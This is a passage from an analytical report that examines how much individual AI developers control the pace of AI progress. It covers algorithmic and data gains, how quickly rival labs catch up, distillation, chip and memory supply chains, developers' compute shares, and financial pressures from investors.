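They then trained models of increasing size with two architectures: the Transformer, which underlies nearly all current language models, and the LSTM, which it replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as performance improved. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352 for the switch to Transformers. The "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted contributes 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. The 352 is uncertain because, as Epoch AI points out, the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude.

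Both of the big innovations came from Google. Its researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and its subsidiary DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule in 2022. Cottier and colleagues traced the origins of the methods in the ten largest publicly documented language models of mid-2023 and found that Google's were the most widely adopted, even without counting DeepMind's. Developers had adopted OpenAI's methods about a third as often as Google's.

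Much of what a regression counts as shared progress began inside one company, which chose to publish it. Once everyone uses a method, it raises the shared term δ and adds nothing to the inventor's company effect ν, so a company whose ideas everybody copies can have a small company effect. The extent of Google's influence is still uncertain, because nobody knows how soon another laboratory would have found something like the Transformer.

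The Transformer also became more valuable because other companies, including Google's rivals, trained much larger models. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large models that share the same design. The design's efficiency advantage appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Measured "algorithmic progress" can therefore continue for years without anyone inventing anything, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as moderate evidence that limits on algorithms would fail without limits on compute. If one developer stopped publishing or doing research, its rivals could still get more out of methods they already have.

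The causation may also run the other way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up at the time. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that the best advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. If so, fewer organisations could have made the same discoveries, and a developer that made one is harder to replace than a small university group with a good idea.

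Better data may matter more than any of these algorithms. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argued this, and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested it by training small models with different combinations of public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Replacing the oldest data with the newest helped as much as using 12 times more compute, while replacing the oldest recipe with the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times more. This fits with Gundlach and colleagues' result, because the comparison starts two years after the Transformer, the only architectural change they found to have a very large effect.

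Patel and Han warn that clean data may matter less for large models, and that new recipes may have been valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible. They tested only public datasets, while companies spend heavily on expert-written and synthetic data that they don't publish. If data is the main source of progress, this private data is probably also a source of company effects.

### Reasoning models

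Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, because they had no data on the compute this takes. When they included these models, they found that progress at the frontier depended less on scale, although compute remained the largest factor.

OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, would have needed about nine times more training compute to match o1 on a set of PhD-level science questions. Estimates for other tests and pairs of models range from 1 to 100 times, centred near 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute. Roughly half of the gain seems to come from this training and half from letting the model think for longer.

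A factor of ten is more than all the shared progress that Mertens and colleagues measured over about 20 months, and it began with one company. It also changed where the compute went. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, and for 18 months its gains came from further training of that model, with growing amounts of compute for reinforcement learning. A formula based on parameters and training text would miss most of that. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures around this time. But reinforcement learning, longer answers and spending on inference (running the finished models) all increased within the same few months, so it is hard to say which of them caused the speedup.

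*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers more recent models, using about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of initial training compute. On four of six tests, curves fitted to older models also predicted the best scores of newer ones well. In mathematics, the best score attainable with the same compute kept rising. The paper doesn't estimate how much each company contributed, but the result suggests that compute predicts much of what a model can do, except where developers have found a better way to train for a particular skill.

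Growth rates give another rough check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year and efficiency gains at two- to sixfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, those rates mean compute accounts for between 47% and 70% of the combined growth. Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency gains, including those from the later stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At tenfold, compute's share falls to 41%.

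### From compute to control

How much of the difference between models' scores compute explains depends partly on how much their training compute varies. If every developer trained with the same amount, compute would explain none of the difference, however much it had raised all the scores. So even if compute explained 90% of the difference, that wouldn't show that developers have little control. In the Mertens sample, a model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. The leading developers are much closer together than that, so a company's methods and decisions probably explain more of who is ahead among them than they do in the full sample.

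An efficiency advantage can also be turned into time. If compute grows fivefold a year, an advantage of *F* is worth

months = 12 × ln(F) / ln(5)

A tenfold efficiency gain, such as the one estimated for reasoning, gives a company that has it alone a 17-month lead. By the study's main estimates, OpenAI is about 1.2 times as efficient as Anthropic, which is a lead of six weeks. With the coefficients for larger models, the ratio is 1.75 and the lead is about four months. Neither figure is reliable, because the 95% interval for OpenAI runs from one-fifth to more than 500 times a small developer's efficiency, and Anthropic's is nearly as wide. The study is good evidence that company effects exist, but it can't measure them for the most important frontier companies.

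Compute is also something that a developer decides how to use, at least once it has the chips. Google had plenty in the summer of 2026, yet Albergotti (2026), in *Google doesn't need the LLM crown*, judged its best models to be six months behind on coding. A DeepMind employee told Axios, for *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), that the company hadn't prioritised coding agents because it was racing to defend its search business against ChatGPT. SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* describes Google's model builders and its cloud business fighting over the same computing power, with the cloud business winning. A regression would put a smaller training run down to compute, although here the amount of compute was itself a decision about what kind of company to be. (All three accounts came out before October 2026, when Google published its safety report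 on *Gemini 4 Argon*.)

A developer's ranking also depends on what it trains for. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics in September 2026 but not on software engineering, so decomposing the two scores would credit different companies. Neither score measures how a model behaves, which is what a developer controls most. A company could train its model to refuse to help with a cyberattack without changing its MMLU-Pro score.

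## How quickly rivals catch up

A company effect lasts only until rivals discover or copy the methods behind it. Catch-up times give a rough idea of how long that takes. In 2026 they have ranged from a few weeks among the closest American rivals to eight months or more for followers on tests they couldn't practise for.

### From test scores to months

Many estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from dozens of tests. As scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the method gives each model a capability *C*. It gives each test a difficulty *D*, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope *a*, which is how sharply scores rise around that point. In the standard form of such models, the expected result is

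score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

On a test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, for example, a model with a capability of 155 would score 73% and one with a capability of 145 would score 27%. The calculation finds the values that best fit all the results together, so it can compare models that haven't taken the same tests. The scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

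In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average three months, or about 7 points, behind the leading models. In May 2026, it put the average gap since January at four months, or 8 points. The gap in months is the time since a leading model first reached the open-weight model's score.

The figures in months are less certain than they look. According to Epoch AI, the frontier advanced by 14 points a year after September 2024, and at that speed 8 points would take almost seven months. The mismatch is probably partly because models arrive in jumps. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.4. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months before Kimi's release, but OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro had come within a point of it more than six months before the release. The uncertainty interval around Kimi's score, from 148.6 to 158.0,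 is wider than the average gap.

These are all backward-looking gaps, which measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A leader thinking of slowing down would rather know the forward-looking gap, which is a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated a backward-looking gap of about five months between the best Chinese model and the American frontier, but a forward-looking gap of about 11 months to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

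### Why the choice of tests changes the answer

Moonshot's next large model, Kimi K3, was about six weeks behind the frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular ranking, but about five months behind on preliminary ECI scores. scaling01 points out that short coding problems and agent tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Followers can train hard for these tasks. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems, Kimi K3 was behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

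Developers can also train for particular tests, deliberately or by letting the questions get into their training data. Across 17 tests, open-weight models in 2026 trailed by roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers aren't supposed to see. The private figure is probably closer to the gap in real work, though it may be a little too high. To keep questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can lower the scores.

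Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) give limited evidence from daily use in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the tests they chose, but they still preferred Fable for their own work, partly, they think, because Anthropic has better software around the model.

The gap in hacking skills is longer than the general average. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.2's successor,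 GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on a version of the ECI built from cyber tests.

The six-to-seven-month figure covers a different skill from the three- and four-month figures, so together they don't show a steadily widening gap. Even for general capability, researchers disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time open models took to catch up halved from each era to the next. In the latest era, open models passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six. The halving is weak grounds for a forecast, because there are only three eras and where each begins is a matter of judgment. The 17-test comparison, by contrast, shows the gap growing since January 2025.

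*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, based on a different index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December.

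### The leading closed developers

The most important gap for a developer's influence on AI's pace is the one between it and its nearest rival, which may be another closed developer. The table uses scores Epoch AI published in mid-2026. The last column shows how long before each model's release another developer's public model first scored at least as high.

| Developer | Its best model | Released in 2026 | ECI score | Months behind |
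|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.3 | First |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 161.0 | 1.5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 155.1 | 0.5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April | 154.6 | 3.9 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | 153.2 | 6.0 |
| Z.AI | GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 152.7 | 6.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 17 April | 148.9 | 8.3 |

Google's lag had grown from half a month to about four months by June because it hadn't released a better model. xAI, which has closed models and a great many chips, was further behind than Alibaba and Z.AI. The order at the top can also change when scores are recalculated. In Epoch AI's May table, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 points, ahead of everything released before it, but the later table puts it behind OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out two weeks earlier.

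OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Release schedules explain much of this turnover. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that Anthropic and OpenAI have together released a model every 51 days on average in the latest era. When two evenly matched companies take turns releasing models, each will often lead for about the time between releases, even if neither is ahead in research.

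If either company stopped, the other would probably reach the same capabilities within a couple of months. If both stopped, followers would have a larger gap to close, and how long they took would depend on how they had been keeping up.

### How followers keep up

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could compete. They can invent better methods, but the leaders can too, and they have more computing power for experiments. Smaller companies can also copy published methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

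Rivals can also catch up by hiring, because researchers take what they know with them, for instance from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. But the leaders can usually pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. This gap draws researchers towards the leaders, so staff movement may help rivals less than it first appears to.

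Rivals get some of the most useful information for free. Once one company has shown that something works, others know that the effort is worthwhile and roughly where to look. *Keeping up with the GPTs* compares this to the four-minute mile, which many runners managed soon after the first. A follower can also avoid repeating some of the leader's failed experiments, though apparently not most of them, since Z.AI and another Chinese company, MiniMax, still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs.

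Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, is the way of catching up that depends most directly on the leader. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1, scored 73% on competition mathematics and 62% on PhD-level science questions, compared with R1's 80% and 72%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 29% and 34%, so the model being trained can't be too small. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

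Followers still need chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Chinese developers have made up part of the shortfall by renting American chips in other countries. If Moonshot loses that access entirely, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for large amounts of such computing. Chips and distillation can partly replace each other, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that wider distillation could weaken American chip controls.

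### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

In the best-known case of catching up, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, on 20 January 2025. Raschka puts the gap at 130 days.

On tests typical of that period, Cloutier and colleagues find that R1 was still 12 points behind o1 on their 100-point scale. An updated R1 closed that gap on 28 May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. DeepSeek's lag can therefore reasonably be put at about four months, if measured to its first full reasoning model, or about twice that, if measured to its first model as good as OpenAI's.

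DeepSeek also caught up with little compute. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and speculates that o1 took ten times as many. DeepSeek had much of what it needed before it could have learned much from o1. It was already training V3, the general model on which it built R1, and had developed its own reinforcement learning method, GRPO.

DeepSeek's speed also suggests an early start. It showed a preview of R1 on 20 November 2024, about ten weeks after o1-preview, whereas *Keeping up with the GPTs* uses three months as a typical length for a new training run. DeepSeek may have needed less than three months, because adding reasoning to an existing model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch. But Cloutier and colleagues note that every major lab was publishing research on longer thinking by mid-2024, so the idea was public before o1 proved its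 value.

However, several developers released reasoning models within months of o1, apparently in response. Most likely, they already had the idea, and o1 led them to put more people and chips into it. In that case, OpenAI brought R1 forward by some months, perhaps a year, but probably not by several years.

After R1's success, several Chinese companies followed its example and began releasing open weights. Baidu cited DeepSeek when it gave up its commitment to closed models.

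### Would followers have arrived anyway?

A short gap is compatible with very different amounts of dependence on the leader. Suppose that a follower makes progress through its own work at a rate *h*, and that it also learns more from the leader the further behind it is:

follower's progress per year = h + k × gap

Suppose two followers are each 8 points behind a leader that advances 14 points a year. The first gains 12 points a year through its own work and 2 by learning from the leader (*k* = 0.25). The second gains only 4 through its own work and 10 by learning from the leader (*k* = 1.25). Both advance 14 points a year and stay 8 points behind, so their catch-up times are identical.

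If the leader stops, the independent follower catches up after about seven months and is 17 points past the leader's final level after two years. The dependent follower takes a year to catch up and is only 4 points past that level after two years. The leader would have gained 28 points in those two years if it had continued. With only the independent follower remaining, the frontier after two years is therefore about ten months behind where it would have been, and with only the dependent follower it is nearly 21 months behind.

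The LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) also distinguishes homegrown capability, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, from capability that Chinese developers obtain through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning staff and the use of American models. The more they depend on the second kind, the more slowing American companies would slow them too. In *America First*, mtslive hopes this effect would be large enough to make a treaty unnecessary, but admits that nobody has measured the dependence.

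The most direct evidence so far is the delay of Z.AI's GLM-5.5, which was planned for November 2026. One of The Business Times' anonymous sources blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.AI then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. If the source is right, Z.AI relied on American models enough that losing them delayed it by weeks or months. It may still be able to progress without them. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, a redesign of an existing model with a quarter of GLM-5.5's planned parameters.

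The scale of distillation is a poorer guide to how quickly rivals catch up. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by the American policy group SCSP, collects Anthropic's allegations that four Chinese companies obtained at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes 28.8 million to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Moonshot's alleged total was about an eighth of Alibaba's, yet it later built the stronger model, Kimi K3. The counts cover different periods and include only the exchanges Anthropic detected. Anthropic also has a stake in the argument, since it used the threat of distillation to call for tighter export controls, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

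The timing is some evidence for independence. By SCSP's reading of the ECI, the gap between the countries shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. The gap was narrowest a year before the first disclosure SCSP cites. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, but campaigns that began later can't easily explain the biggest convergence.

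scaling01 found that Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. Distillation could explain that, but so could training for the tests or the advantage of using methods that others have already worked out.

This evidence suggests that Chinese developers would keep improving if the best American models stopped advancing, but somewhat more slowly. The evidence is too thin to estimate how much more slowly, and little of it concerns how far OpenAI, Anthropic and Google depend on one another. Those three have similar resources and do much more of their own research, so if any one of them stopped, the other two would probably slow down less than Z.AI or Moonshot would.

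### Models the public can't use

Public gaps start on the day a leader releases a model, which may be months after it finishes training. If the leader holds its models back for longer than its followers do, the true gap is larger:

true gap = public gap + leader's delay − follower's delay

GPT-4 was released 218 days after it finished training, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos Preview's training and the public release of Fable 5, which has about the same ECI score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was released 64 days after Fable 5.1. If Anthropic had held Fable 5.1 for 114 days after training, and Moonshot had held Kimi K3.1 Pro for 30, the gap between the dates the two models finished training would be 148 days, or nearly five months.

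This affects who appears to be leading, as well as by how much. OpenAI comes first in the table because GPT-5.5 Pro was publicly available in April 2026. But Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, and scaling01 estimates its score at about 161, the same as GPT-5.5 Pro's. OpenAI presumably also had its model for some time before releasing it, so outsiders can't tell which company reached that score first.

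### Will automated research lengthen leads?

A head start could compound if the leader's models speed up its own research. In April 2026, *Keeping up with the GPTs* described the gains from this as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but predicted that this would change within a few years.

Accounts from inside the companies differ on how much AI is speeding up their progress. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. In November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements could be true if research is also getting harder, because DeepMind would then need more help to keep the same pace.

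Trends in test scores are ambiguous as well. scaling01 calculated in July that Anthropic's models were improving by 25 ECI points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, while OpenAI's were improving by 14. The difference might be an early sign of a compounding lead at a company that uses its own models heavily. But Anthropic had been behind on this index for most of 2025, so some of its improvement was catching up.

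Catch-up times also wouldn't quickly reveal such a change. If automation raised the leader's speed by half, from 14 points a year to 21, and did nothing for the two followers described earlier, the independent follower's gap would grow from 8 points to 14 in a year. At the leader's new speed, that is only eight months of progress, up from seven before. The dependent follower would be 12 points behind, which is still seven months. So the short gaps of late 2026 don't rule out that automation is already giving the leaders an advantage.

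Leading developers sell the models that speed up their own research, so followers may get some of the same speedup. According to tilmanr and Schaeffer, Chinese developers progress partly by using American models. A leader could keep its best model for internal use, which would also prevent rivals from distilling it, but it would give up that model's revenue while still paying for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power.

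## Chips, power, money and the wider economy

In 2026 even the richest companies struggled to find computing power for sale. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) described the supply chain for AI chips as highly inelastic, meaning output hardly rises when buyers offer more money, and as dominated at its key steps by a few companies. They saw this as an opportunity for governments. For a developer, it means supply over the next two or three years depends mostly on factories that other companies have already planned.

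### From lithography machines to electricity

The chip supply chain starts in the Netherlands, where ASML builds the only machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns. Each machine costs about $200 million. ASML plans to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and was considering a similar rise for 2028, according to *Europe's most valuable company says it cannot build chip kit fast enough* (Ingham, 2026). In October 2026, ASML warned that supply would still fall short of demand in both years. Some customers already want to place orders for 2030.

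TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs, is one of the main buyers of these machines. Counterpoint Research (2026) put TSMC's share of the contract chipmaking market at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, with Samsung at 6% and China's SMIC at 5%. This market includes older kinds of chip, so the figure probably understates TSMC's share of AI chip production. SemiWiki reports that C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, has said a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output.

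AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) shows Samsung's share rising 12 percentage points in a single quarter, so market shares can shift quickly even when total supply is tight. SK hynix told investors in October that its output was effectively sold out for the next three years and that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply (董, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, 2026). SK hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030. Some customers have reportedly switched from stacks of twelve chips to stacks of eight, to spread the memory over more processors.

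| Step | Main companies | Share | Time for new capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | 100% | Supply short of demand in 2027 and 2028 |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC | 75% of revenue | Three to five years to full output |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue (rounded) | Shortage expected until 2030 |
| Ownership of AI computing power | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% between them | Weeks to three months to install delivered chips |

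Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design the accelerators, the processors that do most of AI's calculations, but rely on outside factories to make them, so lead times depend on TSMC and the memory makers. Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory, is a further bottleneck. Zeng (2026) put TSMC's target for its main packaging method at 125,000 wafers a month.

Once the chips arrive, installation is fast if a building and enough electricity are ready. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, needed about three months in early 2025 and weeks by the end of that year. Electricity has no single supplier like ASML, because each data centre depends on its local grid or its own generators. New power plants and grid connections commonly take years. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes, and the company expects to have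 more than ten gigawatts in 2027.

Power looks less likely than memory to be the tightest limit in 2027. SK hynix expects cloud companies' secured power capacity to grow by more than 100% that year, while their capital spending grows by more than 60%. TSMC has sent staff to inspect construction and power supply at American data centres, and reports that the cloud companies are well prepared. Both suppliers have a reason to sound confident, since their expansion plans assume that customers will have enough power to run the chips.

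### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

Falling chip prices are the usual example of a trend that no developer controls. They explain less of the growth in computing power than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a long-run improvement of about 30% a year in computing power per dollar, while the largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. Multiplying the two gives

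1.3 × 1.7 ≈ 2.2

so a given year's purchases should buy a little more than twice as much computing power as the last year's. The world's stock actually tripled in 2025. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper chips account for about a third of the growth if the total is 2.2-fold and about a quarter if it is threefold. Most of the rest came from companies deciding to spend more.

Training compute for the largest models has grown even faster, at four- to fivefold a year, but only because frontier developers have been taking a larger share of the world's chips. They have also been competing with one another for those chips. By May 2026 the hourly rent for a high-end AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, which would cancel a typical year's improvement in price-performance for anyone signing a new lease.

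AI capital spending may not keep growing at its current rate for long. It was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of the world's economic output, and another three years of 70% growth would take it to nearly 5%. Frontier developers' compute has been growing about fourfold a year, partly because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI calculates that once their share stops rising, capital spending would have to more than double every year to sustain that growth. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Otherwise frontier developers' compute will grow more slowly, whatever any one of them wants.

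### How large each developer is

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers used at the end of 2025. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do as many calculations. The table gives the world share as a range because some of the chips sold had not yet been installed, and the total running by then could have been 16 million or 12 million H100-equivalents.

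| Developer | H100-equivalents used | Share of the world | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11–15% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10–13% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7–10% | 19% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 6–8% | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 4–5% | 10% |

The figures are rough. DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips between its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and products such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, partly because of export controls.

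A developer's share of computing power puts a rough upper limit on how much it can directly change the pace of AI. In the simple race between firms, suppose that each of the five firms' chance of success is proportional to its computing power. If OpenAI left and nobody took over its chips, the expected wait for the next advance would grow by about 40%. If SpaceXAI left instead, it would grow by 11%. The actual effects are probably smaller, because doubling a laboratory's computing power doesn't usually double its rate of discovery.

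Revenue gives a lower ceiling on how much one developer controls. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly nearing $45 billion by May, but that was still less than 5% of what the world was spending on AI infrastructure. A memory maker can currently earn more from the AI boom than a company that builds the models. Hsiao (2026) reports in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* that SK hynix took in more than $75 billion in the third quarter alone, with an operating margin of 80%.

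A large user base gives a developer influence over how AI behaves, though customers who dislike a change can leave. OpenAI has around a billion users, about one person in eight, so a change in how ChatGPT responds to people in distress reaches far more of the world than OpenAI's share of chips would suggest.

These ceilings may rise quickly. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Their combined share would double in two and a half years and pass 80% within five. After that they could grow no faster than the chip industry, which would be growing largely to supply them.

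### Landlords who are also investors and rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI, five technology companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024. The two developers rent most of their computing power from companies in that group. OpenAI began with Microsoft, then added Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and, in February 2026, Amazon. Anthropic relies mainly on Amazon and Google. In April 2026 it signed multi-gigawatt expansions with both and added CoreWeave.

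Among these suppliers, Microsoft holds a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic. Google also competes with both developers. It owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and allocates around half of its capacity to its cloud business, so it has more chips to rent out than OpenAI uses in total.

A company that invests in an AI developer and also rents it computing capacity loses both rental income and the value of its stake when the developer slows down, so it is unlikely to encourage a pause. It could in principle slow a rival developer by withholding chips, but Google has preferred to earn revenue by supplying them. Having several suppliers gives a developer some protection, although a new supplier can't help much at short notice if its capacity is already full.

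In 2026, SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed to rent Anthropic all of the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic is to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its computing power in 2025. For Colossus 1 alone, that would be $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent, but the share of Colossus 2 lowers the price by an unknown amount. SpaceX gave up about half of the computing power that its own AI developer had been using at the end of 2025. Google has since become a tenant of SpaceX too.

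### What investors will accept

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 gave it thousands of new owners who can sell on any trading day. They have little power to order the company to go faster, because its trust and its founders' company decide most votes. They can still affect what it can afford. In the simplest model of a share price,

value = next year's profit / (r − g)

where *r* is the yearly return that investors require and *g* is the rate at which they expect profits to grow indefinitely. With a required return of 10% and expected growth of 6%, the company is worth 25 times its profit. If a promise to slow down cuts expected growth to 5%, it is worth 20 times, and a fifth of its value has gone. New shares then raise less money, and staff who are paid partly in shares have more reason to listen to a rival's offer.

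A company that didn't need more money could put up with that. But Anthropic's computing commitments exceeded its cash before the offering by nearly $670 billion, and it has to get the difference from customers, lenders or shareholders. OpenAI's position is similar. It plans to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and its reported commitments of $750 billion would take 15 years to spend at that rate. The contracts are probably much shorter, in which case its yearly bill has to rise steeply, and its revenue has to rise with it.

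Even so, investors might accept a short pause in research more easily than the companies suggest. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training and the other half to serve users. When chips are scarce, a developer that stopped training for a month could use the spare capacity to serve more customers, and might earn more that month. The pause would hurt the developer once a rival released something better. For a leading developer that might happen soon, since the median stay in first place has been about seven weeks.

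### Orders that become factories

The supply of chips is nearly fixed for any one developer in 2027, but over five years it depends on what developers order now. Wei told investors in October 2026 that TSMC plans its capacity with its customers and its customers' customers, according to the transcript in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). The customers are companies such as Nvidia, and their customers are cloud companies, whose plans depend on tenants like OpenAI and Anthropic.

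Those forecasts have already changed what TSMC builds. It used to stop adding capacity for a generation of chips once it reached its target, but it is now building more factories for its 3-nanometre generation. It added one of these, in southern Taiwan, because of customer demand, and production there should start in the first half of 2028. It has nearly 20 factories under construction worldwide and a capital budget of $60–64 billion for 2026.

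Memory buyers help pay for expansion more directly. SK hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 large customers, usually for five years, and these already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The customers pay deposits and agree on a price range. These terms give SK hynix confidence to build and make it harder for buyers to change their plans.

If TSMC approved a factory at the end of 2026, the plant would reach full output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. A developer's order therefore barely changes the world's chip supply next year but may noticeably raise it in 2030. The size of that increase depends on the developer's share of new capacity. If OpenAI quadruples its computing power in 2026 while the world's triples, it will take about 16% of the computing power added that year. Anthropic, growing at the same rate, would take another 11%. Companies of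 this size can reasonably treat chip supply as exogenous over a year or two, but not over five.

OpenAI is the developer most likely to have changed the trend itself. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, after ChatGPT showed how many people wanted a chatbot. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, since another company would probably have released a popular chatbot before long, but chip factories that opened a year earlier because of ChatGPT are still a year ahead of where they would have been.

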